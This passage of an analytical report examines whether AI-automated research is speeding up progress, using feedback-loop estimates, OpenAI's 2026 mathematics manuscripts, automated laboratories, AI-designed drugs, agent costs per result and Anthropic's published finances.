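The product, ε × r, measures the strength of the loop. Suppose it is 0.5 and a new idea makes AI 1% better. The resulting increase in research effort makes AI another 0.5% better, which leads to another 0.25%, and so on, for a total gain of 2%. If the product is above 1, each round adds more than the last, and progress accelerates even with no growth in staff or compute. When machines do all the research, ε is 1, so this happens if r is above 1. While people still do part of the work, ε is lower, so r has to be higher than that.

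Nobody outside the companies can observe ε, but the rule about spending shares gives an estimate. If a laboratory spent 10% of its research budget on AI labour, for example, its ε would be about 0.1. With r at 1.39, from the averages that Chan and colleagues used, the product would be about 0.14, far below the threshold of 1. AI labour would need to make up about 72% of the budget before the loop could sustain itself. Chan and colleagues also place current gains below the threshold.

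In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), the technologist Ramez Naam estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If strength means the product of the elasticities, his estimate implies a product between 0.1 and 0.2.

Both estimates came before METR's report, which allows a rough check. Suppose the growth in staff and compute would by itself support progress at a rate g₀. A loop of strength P adds P times whatever progress there is, so the actual rate g settles where g = g₀ + Pg. Rearranging gives:

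g = g₀ / (1 − P)

A loop with a strength of 0.5 therefore doubles the pace. The table applies this to Naam's estimate and METR's figures, assuming that the loop had no noticeable effect before October 2025 and that the new pace has settled.

| Basis | Speed-up due to AI | Strength of the loop | Increase needed to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam, weak end | 1.11 times | 0.10 | 10-fold |
| Naam, strong end | 1.25 times | 0.20 | 5-fold |
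| METR, low figure, all due to AI | 1.3 times | 0.23 | 4.3-fold |
| METR, 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up | 1.7 times | 0.41 | 2.4-fold |
| METR, high figure, all due to AI | 3 times | 0.67 | 1.5-fold |

On this calculation, METR's report makes Naam's estimate look too low. If the loop were as weak as he thought, AI would have raised the pace of progress by at most 25%, and even METR's low figure is slightly above that. But his broader conclusion still holds, because a loop that doubles or even triples the pace is too weak to sustain itself. METR's result is therefore not evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun.

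The assumption that the pace has settled is doubtful. If a new model doubled research effort overnight and nothing changed afterwards, progress would at first be twice as fast as normal, but only a third faster after 4.5 months and less than a tenth faster after a year (with λ and β both at 1 and a normal doubling time of 4.5 months). The loop is weaker than the table suggests if Anthropic's recent models reflect a jump like that, and may be stronger if the pace is still rising. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, but a handful of models is too few to be sure.

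METR's finding about compute also leaves the question open, because METR ruled out only faster growth in *training* compute. Outside inputs were still growing at Anthropic, and more staff or more compute for experiments could account for some of the remaining 20% of the acceleration, or for more than 20% if the 80% figure is wrong.

The strength of the loop will also change as machines take over more of the work. With r at 1.39, a strength of 0.41 corresponds to an ε of about 0.3, and the loop would sustain itself once ε reached 0.72. Anthropic's index rose fast enough in 2026 that this could conceivably happen within a couple of years. But if r is 0.8, which existing estimates do not rule out, the strength would reach only 0.8 even if machines did everything. AI would then make progress about five times as fast as outside inputs alone could support, and its pace would still depend on how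 quickly those inputs grew.

A company could test this more directly than outsiders can. It could fix one research group's staff and compute for a year, give the group each new model as it arrived, and record whether its results came faster and faster. One group's results would not show what happens across a whole company, and the group would benefit from discoveries made elsewhere. But the experiment would hold outside inputs roughly constant, which no published measurement does.

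## What automated research has done in mathematics, laboratories and medicine

AI research runs on computers, but most other research also depends on chemicals, instruments or patients, and releasing a better AI model does not increase their supply. Mathematics needs almost none of them. Laboratory science needs a lot of equipment and materials, and medicine also has to wait for people's bodies to respond.

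### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that the public could not yet use. They report progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it reported progress on roughly one in eleven. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds that nearly all the results came from a single agent responding to a single prompt. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* estimates that the average result took as much computing as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

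Few mathematicians settle an open question in an afternoon, and some of the questions the model worked on are famous. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a person who had proved the model's result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal". If the results hold up, a shortage of people to attempt such problems no longer limits progress on them, at least for those who have the model. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that the model could not solve. Without that list, outsiders cannot tell whether it solves hard problems in general or mostly the more tractable ones.

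It is still unclear how many of the proofs are right. Some come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, in the results Lean has not checked.

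OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. It revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI's own audit found the problems, whereas Infobae credits outside experts. These 17 manuscripts are about 2% of the collection, but that is not an estimate of the error rate, since nobody could have checked the rest in a day.

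Human readers have had trouble with the papers even when they know the subject. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Melissa Lee of Monash University, in an article republished in Superinteressante's *“Matematicalipse”?*, said a senior colleague had found the paper on one of his favourite problems incomprehensible. But Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, thought the papers he had looked at were better at citing other people's work.

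### Whether checking is now the scarce input

Machine checking does not seem to be scarce. In September, the same OpenAI model produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million prize. It took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17, about a fifth as long, to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

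But Lean establishes only that a conclusion follows from the definitions in the code, so someone still has to check that the code matches the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his colleagues, who found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to the written one. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have found two different proofs.

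Experts who can review new proofs are much scarcer than computers. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results, including a disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow certain computations must be. The Verge reported that Russell Impagliazzo, Ramamohan Paturi and Ryan Williams are coordinating the review. Impagliazzo and Paturi helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Another result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI has kept that 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. Few people could do either job, and faster models do not increase the number who can.

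How much this slows mathematics depends on what the results are for. A machine can use a verified theorem in its next proof even if no one understands it, so research by machines alone need not wait for human understanding. People who want to teach a result, apply it or decide what to ask next have to wait until it is understood. An advisory group of mathematicians at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton called the October release the beginning, not the completion, of human understanding of the work, according to ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*.

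The results do not yet show that human cognitive capacity was the limit. Able people had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for decades, so it had not lacked attention. But mathematicians have had only a few months with the machine's proof, and a badly written argument can be as hard to follow as a deep one. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who were also working on the problem, allege that OpenAI had access to their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denies. If the allegation is true, some of the insight behind the proof came from people.

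### Laboratories that run their own experiments

In an automated laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software uses the results to choose the next ones. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's robots to look for a cheaper way of making protein outside living cells. Over six rounds, they tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures. The best one made the protein for 40% less than the previous best method. The experiments covered only one well-studied protein, and people still handled the reagents and improved the protocols.

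In 2025, an MIT system called CRESt did something similar for fuel-cell catalysts. It explored more than 900 chemical compositions and ran 3,500 electrochemical tests in three months, or about 40 a day. One of the catalysts it found delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. Small differences in how the equipment handled a sample could spoil the results, so CRESt's developers added cameras and a model that watched for mistakes and suggested corrections.

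Throughput figures like these mean little if the laboratory misidentifies what it has made. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous operation. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop and their colleagues re-examined the data and concluded in 2024 that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. About two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged less regularly than predicted. The robots mixed and heated powders quickly enough, but the automated analysis of the products was unreliable.

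Such laboratories relieve a shortage of researchers for work in which someone has already chosen the goal and a machine can measure the result within hours. The pace then depends on how many samples the equipment can process and how far people can trust the measurements. Kelly's objection to "thinkism" applies here, because a more capable model can choose better mixtures but cannot make a reaction finish sooner.

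Claims that AI made a discovery in biology are harder to judge. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, the announcement is poor evidence that a machine can replace years of laboratory work, because people had already done much of that work. Claude might still have noticed something the group had missed, but checking this would require a record of everything the model had seen before it reached its conclusion.

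A case from 2025 has the same difficulty. Google's AI co-scientist, a system that proposes hypotheses, took two days to suggest how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had spent about ten years reaching and confirming the same idea, which they had not yet published. However, the system had one of their earlier papers, which contained an important part of the answer. The ten years also included the experiments that confirmed the idea. Penadés could recognise the hypothesis as correct because his group had already done these experiments, whereas a new question would need its own experiments after the system had proposed a hypothesis.

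### From drug candidate to approval

Drug development has unusually good figures on how long each stage takes. The table comes from *How to Improve R&D Productivity* (Steven Paul and colleagues, 2010), which combined industry benchmarks with data from the drug company Eli Lilly. The costs for each drug that reaches the market include spending on all the candidates that failed.

| Stage | Years | Candidates that pass | Cost per launched drug |
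|---|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1.0 | 80% | $24 million |
| Turning them into leads | 1.5 | 75% | $49 million |
| Refining the leads | 2.0 | 85% | $146 million |
| Preclinical tests, including in animals | 1.0 | 69% | $62 million |
| Phase I trials (mainly safety) | 1.5 | 54% | $128 million |
| Phase II trials (first tests of benefit) | 2.5 | 34% | $185 million |
| Phase III trials (large tests of benefit) | 2.5 | 70% | $235 million |
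| Regulatory review and launch | 1.5 | 91% | $44 million |
| Total | 13.5 | 4% | $873 million |

Drug development has become more expensive since then, but this comparison depends on the proportions. If machines could complete the first three stages instantly, a drug would reach patients after 9 years instead of 13.5, a third less time. The money saved would depend on how much instant discovery cost. Paul and his co-authors add 11% a year for the cost of tying up money before a drug earns anything, which raises the total to about $1.8 billion. If instant discovery still cost $219 million, companies would spend that money later, and the total would fall by about 6%. If discovery were also free, the total would fall by 38%.

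Choosing better candidates would help about as much. If twice as many candidates passed Phase II, companies would need half as many at every stage up to that point, and the total cost of each drug would fall by 40%. Each drug would still take 13.5 years, but the same budget would produce about two thirds more drugs. Faster discovery would bring each drug forward by 4.5 years, but more drugs would arrive each year only if companies could also test more candidates.

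Moderna designed its covid-19 vaccine almost instantly, settling on the genetic sequence in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists had published the virus's genome. It could do this because researchers had spent years studying related viruses. American regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, and almost all of that time went on testing and manufacturing. Governments had paid for production in advance, 30,000 people took part in the main trial, and the disease was so common that enough of them caught it within months to show whether the vaccine worked. Testing can therefore take much less than nine years, but shortening it this much took a great deal of money and an epidemic.

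The few AI-designed drugs tested so far have done well in early trials. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, found that 21 of 24 candidates succeeded in Phase I, far above the 54% in the table. Four of ten succeeded in Phase II, close to the usual 34%, but with so few candidates the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 74%.

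The difference between the phases is plausible because safety depends largely on the molecule's properties, which software can optimise, while benefit to patients depends on whether the drug's target matters in the disease. For most diseases, nobody knows that well enough. A more capable model might choose targets better from existing data, but researchers would need Phase II results to confirm that its choices were better.

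Individual drugs have had similarly mixed results. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a treatment for a fatal lung disease, and had a candidate in about 18 months. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, which the company published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. The result is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients, and it was published more than three years after the first people took the drug. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment proved safe in 2023 but worked no better than placebo.

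Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has got further. Takeda announced in December 2025 that the drug had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Its designers relied heavily on physics simulations, so people disagree about whether it counts as an AI drug. By the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any clearly AI-designed drug. In medicine, machines have so far relieved a shortage of researchers in the first third of drug development. The later stages still depend on finding patients, funding trials and understanding disease better.

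### Whether discovery has sped up overall

Impressive individual successes don't necessarily change the overall rate of discovery, so Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in long-running public records in METR's *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (August 2026). They found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, a likely one in mathematics, and no clear one in algorithm optimisation. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain.

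OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, disclosed six vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. The data-transfer program cURL disclosed nine in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026, although 22 of those 36 were of low severity. In the first half of 2026, one database recorded 45% more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Exploitation often comes months or years after disclosure, so this gap may narrow.

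In mathematics, new combinatorics preprints rose from 377 in January 2026 to 743 in July, but preprint counts measure activity more than progress. Cunningham and Rush also counted solutions to problems on five established lists, which researchers could not have tailored to AI. By August, AI had helped solve three of these problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, for which Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a counterexample. A list of 78 problems in computational geometry showed no acceleration. These numbers are too small to prove much, and they predate OpenAI's results of September and October.

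It is harder to explain why progress in optimisation has not accelerated. The chess engine Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, with no sign of a change, and none of the gains came from AI. Yet a computer can test a faster algorithm in minutes, without a laboratory or patients. AI therefore does not always speed up discovery where ideas are quick to test, and the need for physical work cannot be the only thing that separates the fields that have sped up from those that have not. Cunningham and Rush suggest that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities than on optimisation, or that AI companies may keep their best algorithms secret. Diminishing returns could also have played a part, since experts had already spent years improving programs like Stockfish.

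*Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi et al., 2025) estimates that adopting AI writing tools was associated with a rise of roughly 36 to 60% in a scientist's preprint output, depending on the field. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, by August 2026 mathematicians acknowledged using AI in a quarter of their preprints, up from 4% in April, and credited it with a substantial contribution to the research in 6%.

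More papers may not mean more knowledge. Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, found that preprints do not contain more figures, tables or theorems than they used to. Output per author had grown since late 2022, but mostly because papers had more coauthors. References have also become less reliable. An audit of nearly 2.5 million medical papers, summarised in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, found that one in 277 published in early 2026 cited a paper that did not exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

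A once popular piece of evidence has also been discredited. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, reported that AI helped materials scientists discover 44% more materials. MIT later concluded that the paper "should be withdrawn from public discourse", according to a comment on *Is AI Hitting a Wall or Moving Faster Than Ever?*

AI may also affect what scientists choose to study. Brand found the fastest growth in papers about AI itself, whose titles and abstracts had become more alike. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues examined about 41 million papers, most of them from before chatbots. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but their work as a whole covered a nearly 5% narrower range of topics. Productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner, so AI need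 not have caused the whole difference in output. The narrowing could be because AI works best on questions with plenty of data. If so, more machine researchers would help least with questions with little data, until somebody did the experiments to collect it.

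## Whether automated research needs less money or more

Experiments cost money whether people or machines design them, and machine researchers cost money too. If the machines make a given piece of research cheaper, a fixed budget buys more of it. Total spending may still rise, because people may buy far more research when it is cheaper. In AI, the price of a given level of ability has fallen several-fold a year. Yet Anthropic spent about five times as much on research and development in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026).

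### What an agent costs per result

Anthropic had to publish its accounts in a prospectus before it first sold shares to the public in November 2026. It spent $1.71 billion on about 5,300 employees in a single quarter, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026). Nearly two thirds of that was pay in shares. The average employee cost about $115,000 for the quarter excluding shares. Over 500 working hours, that is roughly $230 an hour, or about $650 with shares included. Many of these employees are not researchers, so this is only a rough guide to what a researcher costs.

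*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) records the price and working time of every run in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working as an agent, solved an open mathematical problem. The runs cost between $9 and $22 an hour at OpenAI's list prices, and most cost about $15.

An hour of the agent's time is therefore about fifteen times cheaper, but the cost of a finished result also depends on failures, experiments and checking. Suppose a task takes either of them 16 hours and needs $500 of computing for experiments. The agent succeeds in one run out of four, and a person spends an hour checking each run. (The hourly prices are real, but the task is invented.)

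| | Person | Agent, one run | Agent, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours of work | $3,680 | $240 | $960 |
| Computing for experiments | $500 | $500 | $2,000 |
| One hour of human checking per run | none | $230 | $920 |
| Total | $4,180 | $970 | $3,880 |

The agent saves only 7%. In general:

expected cost per result = (agent's work + experiments + checking) / success rate

If the agent succeeded half the time, a result would cost $1,940. If its thinking were free but it still succeeded only once in four runs, a result would cost $2,920. For this task, doubling the agent's reliability saves more than making its thinking free. The example slightly favors the person over the agent, since it assumes that she never fails and that nobody checks her work.

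Reliability depends partly on how people describe the task and how long they let the agent think. In one programming task from *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent given only the original bug report solved the problem 47% of the time at its lowest thinking effort and 99% of the time at higher settings. With better-structured descriptions, it almost always succeeded. A setting that halves the price of each run saves no money if the agent then needs twice as many runs.

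### Cheaper ability and dearer frontiers

AI companies charge by the token, but the price per token doesn't predict the total cost well. In the same study, about 90% of the tokens at low effort were text the model had already processed, which is billed at a discount and accounted for 27% of the cost. The agent's output was under 4% of the tokens but more than half of the cost. A newer model with cheaper tokens can therefore cost more to use if it writes more of them.

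Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided this problem by calculating the cost of running a whole benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated that the price per token for a given level of performance was falling 10- to 1,000-fold a year. They found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell only about 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and stronger competition, they attribute about a threefold yearly fall to better algorithms. The evidence is much weaker for software engineering than for science questions and mathematics, and the software engineering data are compatible with no fall at all.

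Over the same period, running the best available model became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year, because the leading models were larger and reasoned for longer. On a test of graduate-level science questions, about half of the measured progress coincided with higher spending per run. A laboratory may therefore have to pay more every year to keep using the best model, though it can save a great deal if last year's ability is enough.

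The trend since then is unclear. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) tried to measure the quality-adjusted price per completed task by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of tokens it uses on a fixed set of tests. The central estimate is that the price rose, but the data are equally compatible with a substantial fall. Token counts existed only for July and August 2026, so the estimate assumes that each model used the same number in earlier months. The result is too uncertain to be evidence that prices have stopped falling. Anthropic says that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5.

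### What $220,000 bought in mathematics

Most published figures on the cost of machine discoveries leave out failed attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom tried to include them. Bloom chose 68 open conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised. He considered each one difficult and interesting enough that a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five AI models each attempted every conjecture once, with up to $300 and 72 hours per attempt. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four solved none. At $300 an attempt, GPT-6 Astra's 68 attempts cost about $20,000, or roughly $10,000 per solution.

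Excluding shares, Anthropic pays about as much for 43 hours of an average employee's time. That seems cheap for a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for decades. The older models failed, so the falling price of their level of ability did not help here, at least within this budget.

The $10,000 figure is slightly too low. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the experiment used those of an older model, which turned out to be about half as high. At Astra's actual prices, most failed attempts cost $545 to $572, and the whole run cost about $37,000. The run also produced a third solution, which Adamczewski and Bloom did not count because it had cost $405. Including it, the cost was about $12,000 per solution.

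They then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Altogether it solved five of the conjectures, for over $220,000 in computing. The $200,000 spent on top of the $20,000 run bought three more solutions at about $67,000 each, although some of it went on solving the same problems again and testing different set-ups. The successful runs cost about $4,600 in total, or 2% of the money. Nearly all the rest paid for failures, including 172 attempts on 56 conjectures that Astra never solved.

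These failures were concentrated on particular conjectures, whereas the formula above assumes that attempts fail independently. Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, but failed every attempt at most of the others. Paying for more attempts at a problem that is too hard for the model is a waste, but nobody knows in advance which problems are too hard. A mathematician who could guess would save far more money than cheaper tokens would.

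This is a reason to be careful with OpenAI's own figures. In August, OpenAI said that the tokens needed to solve ten major problems would cost roughly $2,000, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is about $200 a problem, not far from the average of about $320 for the five Erdős conjectures if one counts only the cheapest successful run for each. But OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success, and eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that it did not disclose how many or what those attempts cost.

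The Erdős test may also overstate the cost of the mathematics alone, because the model had to write every proof in Lean within its budget. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an earlier result on another Erdős problem took 18 pages as a written proof and 1.2 million lines of code in Lean. Writing in Lean replaces much of the human checking in the worked example, but can itself be a large project.

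### How AI companies divide the money

Anthropic's accounts give some idea of how a heavily automated research organisation spends its money. The figures below come from Tom's Hardware, which had to estimate the last row.

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14-fold |
| All computing and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8-fold |
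| Computing to serve paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion | 2.3-fold |
| Computing for training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion | 4.9-fold |

Anthropic spent about $3.1 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, including people in sales and administration. So computing made up at least two thirds of its combined spending on research staff and research computing. By the rule that the input with the larger share of spending is the tighter limit, 1% more computing would speed up Anthropic's research at least twice as much as 1% more staff. The true ratio is probably higher, because the rule assumes that a company can buy as much of each input as it wants, and Anthropic says it has consistently had less computing power than it could use.

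The prospectus does not separate the computing that trains models from the computing that runs experiments or AI researchers, so it does not show how large AI labour's share is. One clue is that in April 2026 Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at the prices customers pay, exceeded its monthly personnel costs (excluding shares) for the first time, according to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Rai, 2026). Serving customers costs about 15 cents of each dollar they pay. If internal use costs the same to serve, the computing behind it cost Anthropic only about 15% as much as its staff that month. But a company short of chips could have sold that computing to customers, so its internal use costs it the full price in lost sales.

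Automation has not reduced Anthropic's payroll, although its employees said in October that AI made them 12 times as productive. The company's headcount rose more than fivefold between the end of 2024 and September 2026, and its personnel costs in the latest quarter were 3.5 times those of a year earlier.

### Why cheaper research can raise spending

Whether a lower price raises or reduces spending depends on the price elasticity of demand. If the price falls to a fifth and the elasticity is e, purchases multiply by 5^e and spending by 5^(e−1). Spending therefore falls by 55% if the elasticity is 0.5 and more than doubles if it is 1.5.

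Demand for AI has been strong enough to put it in the second group. If the price of a given ability kept falling 5- to 10-fold a year while Anthropic's revenue rose 14-fold, its customers bought the equivalent of 70 to 140 times as much. If lower prices caused all of that increase, the elasticity of demand would be above 2. This estimate is too high, because better models also opened up new uses and many businesses were only just learning about the existing ones.

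Research can behave in the same way because usually many more questions are worth a little money than a lot. Suppose a laboratory has ten questions worth at least $10,000 each to answer, and 200 worth at least $1,000. When the price of an answer falls from $10,000 to $1,000, the laboratory's sensible budget doubles from $100,000 to $200,000. If only 50 questions were worth at least $1,000, the budget would instead fall to $50,000.

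Competition also discourages AI companies from keeping the money they save. According to *Anthropic's S-1* (OnlyCFO, 2026), models released within the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A company that learned to train the same model for half the price could cut its research budget, but its sales would probably collapse if its rivals spent their savings on a better model. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes recursive self-improvement as the core of Anthropic's business plan and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

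### From revenue to computing power and back

Better models bring in revenue, which buys computing power, which helps produce better models. Kurzweil described this kind of loop at his speech-recognition company, but Anthropic's is much larger. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). It was $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026).

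Computing cost Anthropic 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that the company made its first operating profit, of nearly $1 billion, in the second quarter. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion and still held about $132 billion of it. Anthropic had more cash than it could quickly spend on chips, so money was not its tightest limit in 2026.

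Anthropic's future computing bills are much larger. Its agreements for computing power add up to about $800 billion over the next decade. The five largest would cost about $103 billion a year on average once suppliers have delivered everything. To keep computing at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would then need sales of about $187 billion a year, or 2.8 times its pace in the third quarter. Sales grew by 45% in that quarter. At that rate, they would reach the required level in less than nine months, but at 10% a quarter they would take nearly three years.

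Investors evidently expect Anthropic to grow fast. Its share sale raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and valued the company at about $2 trillion, 30 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. To consider that price fair, an investor has to believe that customers will keep buying much more AI, that competition will not force prices down to cost, and that Anthropic will still have one of the best models in several years.

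The loop could break at any step. Muppidi and Hirsch explain in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers account for about a quarter of the company's revenue and that many customers can cut their spending at any time. OnlyCFO doubts that most businesses buying more AI have seen their own growth improve enough to justify it. If customers cut back, Anthropic would still owe Google and Amazon their minimum payments, even if it didn't use the computers. However, it can leave its largest agreement for Nvidia chips, with SpaceXAI, at 90 days' notice from early 2027. Growth has already slowed from the second quarter, when revenue rose about 2.5-fold.

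Some of the money Anthropic raises also returns to the investors who supplied it. Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with the company. Their investments partly finance their own sales, so they are weaker evidence of confidence than money from investors with nothing to sell. Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, partly because it had ordered the chips 12 to 18 months earlier, when it expected less demand. The ratio could fall when the next deliveries arrive.

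### Who can afford automated research

A company that runs its own models pays only for the computing, while outsiders pay the list price. If Anthropic's 15 cents on the dollar applied to research agents, work that cost a university $300 would cost the company about $45, at least when it had chips to spare. Companies also use their best models before anyone else can. OpenAI's mathematical results in October came from a model that universities could not buy.

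Falling prices help a university group with anything that an older model can already do. At the rate Gundlach and colleagues found, computing that costs $220,000 would cost $22,000 to $44,000 a year later for the same performance. But by then, others may have solved the interesting problems. By 29 October, two months after the Erdős test appeared, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, many of them in OpenAI's release, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Gundlach and colleagues add that even testing models has become a burden for small academic groups, which increasingly rely on private firms that share only part of their data.

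Small budgets also make research riskier. At Astra's success rate in the fixed-budget test, a group with $3,000 could make ten attempts at conjectures chosen at random and would have about a one in four chance of solving any. A company with $300,000 could make a thousand attempts at similar problems and expect to solve about thirty. The average cost per solution is the same for both, but about three in four of the small groups would have no solutions to report when they applied for their next grant.

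A public agency could reduce this risk by buying attempts for many groups together. Cheaper research might also make up for a falling budget, depending on what the agency's projects spend money on. Suppose its budget falls by 20% and AI halves the cost of the thinking in each project. If thinking makes up 40% of a project's cost, the agency can fund as many projects as before. If it makes up only 20%, as it might where most of the money goes on equipment, materials or patients, the agency has to fund 11% fewer.

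The AI companies' spending may even leave the agency worse off. More demand for scientists raises their pay, as Goolsbee found for government research money, and few universities can compete with an employer that spends over $1 million a year on the average employee. AI companies can recover such costs from customers, but a public agency that pays for a theorem or a study of a rare disease usually has nothing to sell afterwards, so its next budget still depends on legislators.
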